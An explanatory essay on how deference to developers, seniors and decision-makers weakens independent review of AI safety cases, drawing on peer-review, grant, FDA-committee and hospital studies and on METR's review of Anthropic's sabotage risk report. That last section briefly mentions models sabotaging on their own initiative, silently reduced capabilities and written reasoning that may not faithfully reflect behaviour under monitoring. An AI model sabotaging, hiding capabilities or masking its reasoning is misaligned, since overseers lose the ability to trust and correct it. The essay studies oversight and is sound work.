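# Deference to authority in independent review of AI safety cases

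## What a safety-case review is and where deference enters

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and railways have written such documents for decades, and some AI companies have begun to write them for their most capable models. The developer usually wants the system approved, so other people review the document before anyone acts on it. Deference to authority is one way this review can fail. A reviewer gives way to the developer, a senior colleague or the executive who will decide, and so misses a weakness or notices it but doesn't press the point.

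The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries took it up after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, safety had mostly meant following fixed design rules, which critics said did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Some AI companies instead publish a risk report, a written assessment of the risk their models pose, which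 serves much the same purpose.

### One safety case from author to decision-maker

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant to the public. The main claim in its safety case is that releasing the assistant does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar claim. The company supports its claim by arguing that the assistant gives no real help to someone attempting a known kind of attack and cannot devise new kinds. As evidence, it offers a test in which the assistant attempted forty hacking exercises, some built on published weaknesses and some not, and solved three.

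The test result does not establish either claim by itself. The company also has to argue that the exercises are easier than real attacks, so that a system that fails the exercises would also fail at real attacks. Feakins and colleagues regard this connecting argument as a core part of a safety case, and they criticise a published cyber example that attaches evidence directly to a claim without the reasoning.

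A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the safety case. For example, the company's testers ran the assistant on its own, whereas a real attacker would connect it to scanning software and let it retry for days. If those additions raised the score from three to twenty-five, the test would no longer justify either supporting claim. Under the method in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), somebody must then defeat the defeater, either by showing through closer analysis that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the argument to remove it. The company could repeat the test with the extra software.

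Buhl and colleagues describe three stages that a safety case normally passes through. First, the developer writes it. Reviewers then check whether the supporting claims imply the main one and whether the evidence supports those claims, and they may repeat some of the tests. Finally, the decision-maker, who may be a person or a body, uses the result to accept or reject the safety case. In practice the stages can merge. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating safety-case review, describes a common arrangement with only two parties, in which the developer reviews its own case and a certification authority accepts it.

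A reviewer who defers on a single step can leave a safety case looking much stronger than it should. Barrett, Fox and colleagues analysed part of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so reaching 95 per cent overall takes about 99.3 per cent in every one (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). If a reviewer privately puts one component at 80 per cent but leaves the developer's 99.3 unchallenged, the decision-maker still sees 95 per cent overall, when the reviewer's figure would reduce it to about 77. Real arguments are rarely this simple, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain. They also caution that a claim with several separate lines of support might fare better.

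### What makes a reviewer independent

Independent review is the examination of a safety case by people who did not write it and do not answer to those who did. Software engineers define independence more exactly. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's programme for independent verification and validation of software, follows a professional definition with technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means that reviewers apply their own expertise to the developer's work. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the review and that the reviewers choose what to examine, which methods to use, what schedule to follow and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that the budget sits outside the developing organisation. A reviewer can easily have one kind of independence without the others. For example, a professor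 with her own test methods may still depend on the company for access, the timetable and her fee.

A company's internal review team has the best access and can start work early, but it has the same employer, and often the same chief executive, as the safety case's authors. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the company write, review and stress-test the safety case. This gives the review team some independence from the authors, but the company still funds both.

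An outside reviewer works for another organisation, such as a research group or an audit firm, but may still lack managerial independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its member firms choose when to engage outside assessors and how deeply. It also distinguishes reviewers who check the developer's own tests and reasoning from assessors who use their own methods. This difference affects deference because a reviewer who works within the developer's framework starts from the developer's idea of what could go wrong.

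An advisory board gives the leadership an opinion, but the leadership makes the decision. The board's members may be outsiders, employees or a mixture. A regulator can both review a safety case and make the decision. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants certain licences. It has a separate budget and legal powers, but Buhl and colleagues warn that a regulator that assesses safety cases instead of writing specific rules may rely more on the industry for information and develop less expertise of its own.

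A more independent reviewer therefore tends to know less about the system under review. Buhl and colleagues note that a company's ethics board is more independent than its internal safety team but has less time and less hands-on experience with the models. More independent reviewers have to take more of the developer's account on trust, so independence alone does not prevent deference and may even encourage it.

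### Authority gradients and the places where deference occurs

An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes it harder for a person to challenge someone above them. The term comes from aviation. *King of the castle* (2023), an interview study of railway network controllers in Australia and New Zealand, recounts that Edwards wrote in 1988 of a "trans-cockpit authority gradient" between pilot and co-pilot. Researchers call a gradient steep when the difference in power is large and shallow when it is small. According to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* brought the idea into medicine.

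An authority gradient can exist even when neither person is the other's boss. The railway study concerned gradients between controllers and the train drivers and track workers who need their permission to move, and compared these with the unequal weight hospitals give to surgeons and nurses. A gradient can also exist between a large AI company and a small outside reviewer. Nobody at the company can give the reviewer orders, but the company has more staff and data and is better known.

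Deference here means giving another person's judgement more weight than the evidence for it warrants, or keeping silent about one's own. Everyday usage also includes sensible reliance on others. (Writers on AI safety cases separately use "deference" for a type of argument in which a developer relies on other AI systems' judgement that a model is safe.) Dissent means stating disagreement with the conclusion that the review or the decision-maker is about to reach. A reviewer who keeps a doubt private has not dissented, and nobody else can act on the doubt.

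In the invented example the doubt about extra software could disappear at any of three points:

- **Reviewer to developer.** The reviewer raises the doubt. The company's engineers reply that they tried such software informally and it made little difference. The reviewer strikes the point from the list without asking for the results.
- **Junior reviewer to senior reviewer.** A junior member of the review team has built attack software and suspects that it would transform the score. The senior reviewer opens the meeting by calling the safety case the best she has read, and the junior member lets the matter drop.
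- **Review body to decision-maker.** The reviewers agree that the doubt is serious, but the chief executive has already announced a launch date. They describe it as "some residual uncertainty" and recommend release.

The softened wording in the last case is hard to correct later. Barrett, Fox and colleagues observe that the executives who decide on deployment may have a limited technical background. Such executives are unlikely to recognize a doubt that the reviewers have worded vaguely. When reviewers defer at every point, the review becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the developer's argument.

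The timing of a review adds to the pressure on reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. But they note that such reviewers mostly arrive towards the end. By then the system exists and people are waiting to use it, so an objection is more disruptive than it would have been a year earlier.

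### Believing the senior person and fearing the cost

A reviewer may defer to the engineers because she believes they know better. When they reassure her, she assumes they must have looked into the matter and sincerely changes her view. Another reviewer may still think the engineers are wrong but say nothing, because she expects that disagreeing would lose her a promotion, future access or a colleague's goodwill. Both sign the same report, with no objections. More evidence might change the first reviewer's mind, but it would do little for the second, who already has doubts and needs a safe way to state them.

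Studies of hospitals show deference out of fear most clearly. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of research on disagreement among clinicians, reports that trainees consider whether speaking up is safe and whether it is likely to work, and that some fell silent after a reprimand. Among trainees, 71 per cent would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20 per cent would raise unprofessional behaviour. If reviewers of AI systems are similar, they may object to a weak test more readily than to a developer who has held back results. *How safe is too safe?*, on psychological safety in organisations, likewise describes people who feel they have little power as substantially more likely to stay silent.

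*Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre, 2022) offers tentative evidence that authority can sway people even without trust. The experiment paired seventeen student pilots with an airline captain who had been instructed to favour landing. When he chose to land in highly risky scenarios, the students' shift towards his choice correlated with how much authority they saw in him, but showed no clear relation to how trustworthy they found him. The sample is too small to settle the question, and finding someone trustworthy is not quite the same as thinking that he knows better.

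### When deference is reasonable

Some reliance on the developer is unavoidable, and much of it is justified. The developer's staff built the system, watched it train and know which tests they ran on which version. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, makes this point. Buhl and colleagues agree that developers have more and earlier information, and add that some of their knowledge is tacit and hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. A reviewer who disputed every statement about how the model works would waste months and make mistakes of her own. A junior reviewer has similar reasons to rely on a colleague with thirty years in the field. In *How do cultural elements shape speak-up behavior beyond the patient safety context?*, a study of a hospital's obstetrics and gynaecology department, a trainee doctor readily granted that the oldest specialists knew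 far more. The trainee then said, "I don't think that should stop you from having a discussion with that person," which is about the right limit on deference.

Deference stops being reasonable when a reviewer accepts a person's standing in place of evidence that the person could have shown. The engineers in the example may well be right about the extra software, but they say they ran a trial, so the reviewer can ask for the results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer with confidential evidence state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. If none of this happens, the doubt should stay open in the written review. Dropping it on the engineers' word would reverse the burden of proof, because the reviewer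 would be treating the system as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

Whether to defer to the engineers also depends on what the claim is about. They know the model well and can report what it did in the forty exercises, but an outside security specialist may be better able to judge whether those exercises are easier than real attacks. Expertise also doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and the people who know the system best often gain the most from its release.

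Sources disagree somewhat over how closely reviewers should work with developers. The Frontier Model Forum favours repeated exchanges between them to clear up misunderstandings. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want reviewers to judge matters such as the paths to harm and the weight of the evidence for themselves before hearing from the developer or each other, and to hold a group discussion afterwards. The two approaches are compatible if the separate judgements come first. A reviewer who has written down her view can still change it in discussion, but she will know that she changed it and can ask herself why.

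### How much of this anyone has measured

AI safety-case review is very new, and little research has measured deference in it directly. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published their review of a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026, the closest earlier work they knew of was by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had reviewed risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective, although practitioners mostly believe they are.

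Much of the evidence on deference therefore comes from other fields, and it transfers imperfectly. A co-pilot sits beside the captain and has seconds to object, while a safety-case reviewer usually has weeks and can object in writing. The extra time should help, though a written objection also identifies the reviewer who made it. A review panel is more like a cancer meeting than a cockpit. In these meetings, specialists from several disciplines discuss a case under a chair. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* left the effect of the chair's authority on what the others contribute as a question for future research.

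## Experiments on expert reviewers: status, speaking order and silence

The experimental evidence closest to safety-case review comes from scientific journals, grant competitions and drug regulation. In each, experts judge evidence somebody else has assembled and recommend whether to accept it. Hospital simulations and a classic laboratory experiment add evidence on why people who notice a problem keep quiet.

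### The name on the manuscript

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how far an author's standing sways reviewers. It used a finance paper written by Vernon Smith, an economist and Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations at the time and Inoua had 42. A finance journal sent the manuscript to some reviewers under Smith's name, to others under Inoua's and to others with no name. The paper had not been posted or presented before, so reviewers could not identify the authors by searching for it.

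The editor invited about 3,300 researchers and received 534 reports. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. People who volunteer to review a laureate may judge him differently, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had named nobody. These reviewers first saw a name, if they saw one, on the manuscript.

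Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's. About a fifth of those who saw Smith's name wanted to accept the paper as it stood, against about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. They were also more inclined to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions. Safety-case reviewers also judge whether evidence supports a conclusion, and they do so at every step of the argument.

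Fear of offending Smith explains little of this, because the journal kept the reviewers' identities from the authors, so a report could not win or lose a reviewer Smith's favour. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed a famous economist's paper was good, in the way that one good impression of a person influences how people judge everything else about them. Heavily cited reviewers were just as susceptible as the rest.

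The experiment used one paper and two authors at opposite extremes of fame, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in research on peer review, though not what it was testing. It had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so it can't show whether Smith's reviewers were too kind, Inoua's were too harsh, or both. Giving some weight to an author's record is reasonable, but a reviewer who has the whole manuscript should need that record much less than someone who has seen only the title.

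Other experiments suggest that the size of the effect depends on whose standing is involved. Henry, in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, describes a smaller trial with 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal that also gave some support to hiding authors' names. But when researchers asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that varied in the author's country and university, they found only weak evidence of status bias (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*). An AI company's name on a safety case is perhaps more like a university's name than a laureate's, in which case the Smith figures would overstate the problem. If the reviewers know and admire the scientists who wrote the case, the figures may be more accurate.

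### Learning that other reviewers disagree

Reviewers on a panel also influence each other. For *Social Influence among Experts*, first circulated in 2019, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to assess 47 short research proposals in a real competition for small grants. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8 before seeing anyone else's opinion. Then 247 of them saw a range of scores, such as "2-5", attributed to anonymous "other reviewers". The researchers had invented these scores and set the whole range either above or below the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then revise their own scores, but only the original scores counted towards the awards.

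Reviewers changed their scores in 47 per cent of cases, nearly always by a single point and, with one exception, towards the invented scores. Nobody changed a score in 30 control reviews, where reviewers could revise but saw no other scores. Even so, the researchers calculated that one-point changes were enough to matter: only two of six winning proposals would still have won if the revised scores had counted.

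Changing a score isn't a mistake in itself. If several competent people independently think a proposal is weaker than a reviewer does, they may have noticed something, and a reviewer who cares only about accuracy should usually lower the score at least a little. By that standard, these reviewers changed their scores too rarely. Teplitskiy made the same point in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, saying the worry was that some groups revised their scores more than others.

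The most eminent reviewers changed their scores least often. Teplitskiy and colleagues ranked reviewers by h-index, which combines how much a scientist publishes with how often others cite it. After allowing for other differences, the top tenth were 24 percentage points less likely than the rest to change their scores. There was no sign that they were better judges. A reviewer's h-index had almost no relation to how close the original score came to the average of the other genuine reviewers' scores, a rough measure of accuracy but the only one available. Women revised their scores about 13 per cent more often than men, and more often still in fields where men predominated. When a panel discusses a question until its members converge, its verdict may therefore drift towards the views of the eminent members simply because the others are more willing to change theirs.

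The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so none of this came from face-to-face pressure. The effect could well be stronger in a meeting, where a senior colleague can see who disagrees. The scores also came without reasons, whereas a real panel member can explain a doubt and perhaps persuade others.

Reviewers who had given very good scores lowered them 64 per cent of the time, but those who had given very bad scores raised them only 24 per cent of the time. This is mildly encouraging for safety reviews, because a reviewer who has found a serious fault may be harder to sway than an enthusiastic one. It helps only if the reviewer has committed to the low score before hearing from the others, as these reviewers had.

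### Voting aloud and voting together

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, often asks a committee of outside experts for advice on difficult applications. The committee typically meets for a day, hears from the company and FDA staff, discusses the evidence and votes. Until August 2007, members voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they did so. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman called first on Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since the 2007 change, members have voted simultaneously by pressing electronic buttons and explained their votes only after the count.

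In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), Newham and Midjord compared 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted together. Agreement does not prove that anyone copied, because a good drug should get a unanimous vote. To separate copying from independent agreement, they built a statistical model of how a member votes.

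In the model, each member has some private evidence, represented as a number between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 favouring approval. A member votes yes if the probability that yes is the right answer exceeds their personal standard of proof, which averaged 0.58. Some members use only their own evidence, while "herd types" also take account of the votes they have just heard. With the study's average estimates, a herd type who starts with a 50 per cent belief that yes is right will vote yes if their evidence is above about 0.56. If a run of yes votes raises that starting belief to 80 per cent, evidence of about 0.31 is enough. A herd type with evidence of 0.4, mildly against the drug, would therefore vote no at the start of the round but yes after the run of yes votes. Newham and Midjord call this a herd vote.

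Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of the members were herd types, but that only about 9 per cent of votes taken in turn were herd votes, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own evidence. Herd types made up 55 per cent of temporary members and 38 per cent of regular ones. Copying can help when a poorly informed member follows a well-informed one. On average, though, they found that committees would reach the right answer more often if members voted at the same time, because this would avoid the rare runs of copying in the wrong direction.

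*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later analysis of transcripts from 563 committee meetings between 1999 and 2016, suggests that the new rule also changed what members talked about. The researchers used software that places words of similar meaning close together on a kind of map, and measured how much of the map each discussion covered. Discussions after 2007 covered more of it, and in the researchers' model this accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes. Members also put more of their questions to each other, and the quieter ones took a larger share of the speaking time. The proposed explanation is that a member who will not see anyone else's vote has to find out what the others know during the discussion.

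The two accounts compete to some extent, though both support the same voting rule. Once the researchers allowed for the breadth of discussion, the voting rule had no clear effect of its own on unanimity. Newham and Midjord's model does not include the quality of the discussion, so some of what they count as copying may result from narrower debate. But they also used the exact order of votes within each round, which narrower debate would not obviously explain.

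Some evidence suggests that the advice also improved. Among new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from the earlier period later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. Among drugs that reached the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. Committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they had not become stricter.

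These comparisons need caution. Later drugs had spent less time on the market, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals did not. All the committees switched on the same day, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period.

False unanimity matters because it affects the decision-maker. The FDA doesn't have to follow its committees' recommendations, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that it follows about 82 per cent of majority recommendations and 97 per cent of unanimous ones. A member who keeps quiet about a doubt therefore deprives the regulator of the signal that would have made it look again.

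Simultaneous voting also does not change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined split votes by the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when votes were simultaneous. If members simply copied earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often. The study is weak evidence about committees in general because it covers one panel and leaves out unanimous votes, where copying would be hardest to see. It does suggest that panel members should put some of their views in writing before anyone speaks.

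### Trainees who see a senior's mistake

A committee member who follows earlier votes may have changed her mind. In hospital simulations the error is usually obvious, so silence is harder to explain as a change of belief. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould, Naik and colleagues (2013) put anaesthesia trainees in a simulated operating theatre with a patient who had explicitly refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. When a supervisor ordered one anyway, most trainees complied.

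As a remedy, the researchers also tried a team without a hierarchy, but most trainees still did not question the order. Telling a junior reviewer that everyone's view counts equally may achieve just as little if she knows that a senior reviewer will write her reference.

Specific training looks more promising. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman, McLuckie and colleagues, 2017) compared anaesthesia residents who were taught how to word a challenge to a supervisor with residents who had general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency, which suggests that some people stay silent partly because they don't know how to object.

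Junior staff who speak up often do so indirectly. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician deliberately made five scripted errors or lapses of professionalism in front of colleagues who did not know about the script. Across 13 sessions with 39 participants, those with less authority relied mainly on indirect challenges. *Facing hierarchy* gives examples from a study of eight obstetrics residents whose supervisor made a dangerous decision. Some residents only reported the clinical facts, while others arranged the facts to steer the supervisor towards a different conclusion.

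An indirect challenge can work at a bedside, where the senior doctor may take the hint and correct course without embarrassment. It is riskier in a written review because the executive making the decision may miss the hint.

The simulations have small samples, and their results depend heavily on the acting. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the facilitators noticed that their actors seemed dismissive rather than authoritative, which may have made them easier to defy. Emergencies also leave far less time to object than a safety-case review does, so the rates of silence in these studies are probably a poor guide to the rates in a review. The failure of the flat team structure is more informative, because reviewers also bring existing relationships to their work.

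### One ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in each participant's group worked for Asch and on certain rounds gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about a third of those rounds. When Asch planted one person who gave the right answer, conformity fell to roughly a quarter of its previous level.

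Teplitskiy and colleagues note that several participants told Asch afterwards they had knowingly given wrong answers to avoid spoiling his results or angering the others. An ally helps such participants because someone else then shares the consequences of disagreeing. An ally also helps participants who have started to doubt their own eyes, by showing that somebody else sees the same thing.

Asch's participants were students judging line lengths, with no professional reputation to protect. The correct answer in a safety case, which may concern cyberattacks, is rarely obvious, so a single ally may give less reassurance. But the experiment does suggest an easy improvement, which is for all reviewers to write down their doubts before the meeting and for the chair to circulate the list. Two reviewers on the same panel may have the same doubt and each wrongly suppose that nobody else does. The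 list would show them that they share it before either has to speak.

### Five reviewers and one fatal flaw

Simple arithmetic shows how much silence can weaken a panel's review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five reviewers examine a safety case. If the case has a fatal flaw, each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of spotting it. If the case is sound, each has a 0.1 chance of raising a false alarm. Suppose also that the reviewers' chances are independent, so one reviewer missing the flaw doesn't change the chance that another will.

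| How the panel works | Catches the flaw | Holds up a sound case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks freely and any objection stops approval | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |
| The senior reviewer speaks first and, if she approves, the others voice half of what they see | 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.85⁴) = 63% | 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁴) = 27% |
| The senior reviewer speaks first and, if she approves, the others say nothing | 30% | 10% |
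| Everyone speaks freely but three of the five must object | 16% | under 1% |

If all five reviewers speak freely, the flaw gets through only if they all miss it, which has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the senior reviewer speaks first, she catches it 30 per cent of the time. In the other 70 per cent she approves, and each colleague has only a 0.15 chance of both seeing the flaw and mentioning it. All four stay silent with a chance of 0.85⁴, or about 0.52, so their objections add 0.7 × 0.48, or roughly 33 percentage points, to the panel's detection rate. If the colleagues never contradict her, the panel catches the flaw only 30 per cent of the time.

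The majority rule is the worst at catching flaws, even though no reviewer defers to another. There are ten ways to choose three reviewers from five, so the chance that exactly three see the flaw is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 0.132. Adding the chances for four (0.028) and five (0.002) gives a chance of about 0.163 that a majority sees it. When a serious flaw takes unusual expertise to notice, often only one or two people on the panel can see it, and a majority vote overrules them.

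However, the any-objection rule would block 41 per cent of sound cases. A company would not tolerate that for long, and reviewers who knew that a single objection would stop a launch might become more reluctant to object. A better use of the rule is to let any objection trigger a closer look and a written answer, while leaving approval to a later decision. The panel would still flag 83 per cent of fatal flaws, and the sound cases that drew an objection would be delayed but not rejected. The closer look could still reach the wrong answer.

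If the senior reviewer is better at finding flaws than her colleagues, their silence does less harm, but the panel still loses what they would have added. Suppose she spots the flaw 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as each of the others. The panel then catches it 90 per cent of the time if everyone speaks freely, 79 per cent if the others voice half of what they see, and 60 per cent if they say nothing.

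Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because reviewers of a safety case usually read the same document and rely on the same tests. Suppose half of all fatal flaws lie in something the developer never measured, where no reviewer can find them, and each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of spotting any other flaw. Each reviewer's average chance of spotting a fatal flaw is still 0.3, but five reviewers speaking freely now catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49 per cent, of fatal flaws. Encouraging reviewers to speak up doesn't help with flaws that none of them could see. To find those, they need different expertise and evidence of their own.

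### Hidden names, written judgements and simultaneous votes

Hiding authors' names is the remedy supported by the strongest experiment, but it transfers worst to AI safety cases. Only a handful of companies write safety cases for the most capable AI models, and a reviewer with access to the model or its test records will know whose it is. Partial blinding is more realistic. A company can remove the names of the individual scientists who wrote each part of the argument and of the executives who have already endorsed it. It can also pass on reviewers' comments without saying who wrote them, so that the panel weighs a junior member's point before learning who made it.

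Any such rule should be compulsory. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, a study of 156,015 submissions to the physics publisher IOP Publishing, found that when the publisher encouraged authors to hide their names but did not require it, the more prestigious authors were less likely to do so. Blinding also cannot remove every effect of status. The reviewers studied by Teplitskiy and colleagues knew nothing about each other, yet the most eminent were still less likely than the rest to change their judgments, presumably because they knew their own standing.

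Written judgements before discussion suit safety cases much better, because reviewers already work from documents and have time to write. The evidence for this approach is indirect, since none of these experiments compared the accuracy of panels that wrote first with that of panels that didn't. They do show that experts' judgements shift once they learn what others think, and that people of different standing shift by different amounts. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and then revise after seeing a summary of the group's answers, also starts from separate judgements. For a safety case, each reviewer could record the weakest step in the argument, a rough confidence in the main claim and the evidence that would change her mind. The chair should keep these first versions in the file, so that the decision-maker can see which doubts disappeared during the discussion and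 ask why.

Simultaneous voting has the best evidence from real decisions and takes almost no effort to adopt. The FDA committees also resemble a safety-case panel in important ways, since outside specialists review a long technical file from a company that wants approval, and the decision-maker can accept or reject their advice. The biggest difference is that FDA committee members come from outside the agency, while an AI company's internal reviewers may work for the person they are advising. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that a voting rule that draws out dissent could be more valuable in such a hierarchy, because disagreeing is riskier there. That is plausible but untested, and FDA members must still attach their names to their votes after the count. Under the same procedure, an employee who expects to be punished for voting "no" would know as she voted that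 her vote would be disclosed. A company could instead give the decision-maker the votes and reasons without names, though this would make it harder to ask reviewers what they meant.

Unlike an audit trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, none of the experiments changed who chose or paid the reviewers. Their remedies are also designed for a panel of several people, while a small outside group may send only one or two. Voting and a fixed speaking order can't help a single reviewer, so the main protection left is to have her write down her judgement before the developer's staff argue that the case is sound.

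## Outside reviews of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety arguments

Between August 2025 and April 2026, two outside groups reviewed AI companies' safety arguments under almost opposite conditions. METR read Anthropic's confidential drafts and questioned its staff, and Anthropic had some control over what METR published. The second group, six reviewers, worked from a safety case that Google DeepMind had already published and had hardly any contact with the company. The comparison is loose because the companies, documents and reviewers all differed, but each group found problems it would probably have missed in the other's position.

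### What Anthropic showed METR

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because they estimated a level of risk without claiming that it fell below a limit set in advance. METR, which reviewed the report, could therefore tell the public whether the estimate looked right, but it had no agreed limit for passing or failing the model. The review also couldn't delay Opus 4's release, because customers were already using the model.

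According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August 2025, after some METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts. Anthropic sent a small METR team an unredacted draft with the planned public redactions marked, and the two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also supplied samples from its tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence behind its earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not passed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous capability.

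Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a parallel review of the risk report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Bowman and colleagues report that both the internal reviewers and METR endorsed the risk estimate but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it started work. Doubts expressed in an internal review can help outsiders dissent, much as a single ally helped Asch's participants. But the review can also influence outsiders before they form their own opinions, and METR does not mention having its reviewers write down their judgements before reading the draft. The two endorsements are therefore weaker evidence than two fully independent ones would be.

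### The assurance checklist and a corrected answer

METR could not directly check much of the information it needed, because that information was inside Anthropic. Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain capabilities. Another was that Anthropic had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

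A checklist like this makes an omission harder to excuse. A company that leaves a fact out of a risk report can later claim it didn't think the fact mattered, but if it has confirmed in writing that there is nothing else to know, it has made a false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

One of Anthropic's answers to METR was too confident. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to notice signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. The first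 answer apparently reflected miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic then revised parts of its risk report.

METR asked what the answer was based on, unlike the reviewer who took the engineers' word about the coding assistant. It later cited the training pressure in one of the three significant objections in its published review. Bowman and colleagues add that work with both sets of reviewers supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, including some meant to keep the models' written reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

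The episode also raises questions about the answers METR accepted. METR asked for more detail in five areas, and in some of them it still had to take Anthropic's word. For example, Anthropic estimated how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's argument rested partly on the new model's similarity to older ones. Anthropic explained its method at some length, but METR could not directly verify the figures. On whistleblowing, METR had the company's own statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of its safety policy.

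METR tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately for one-to-one conversations. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is a weak check. Suppose that one answer is misleading and that one in five of the relevant employees (an invented figure) would recognise this and say so. An interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the error, while ten such interviews would have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Volunteers might do better or worse than a random sample, depending on whether people with doubts are more likely to come forward.

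### Did Anthropic fix its reports or win METR over?

METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the risk report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about some claim, but METR did not think it affected the main conclusion. A critical issue probably would have affected that conclusion, and METR recorded none in its published reviews. The numbers of minor and significant issues fell as the two organisations corresponded.

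| Version of METR's review | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, earlier draft | 6 | 17 |
| 2025, published | 3 | 9 |
| 2026, on the text of 11 February | 8 | 15 |
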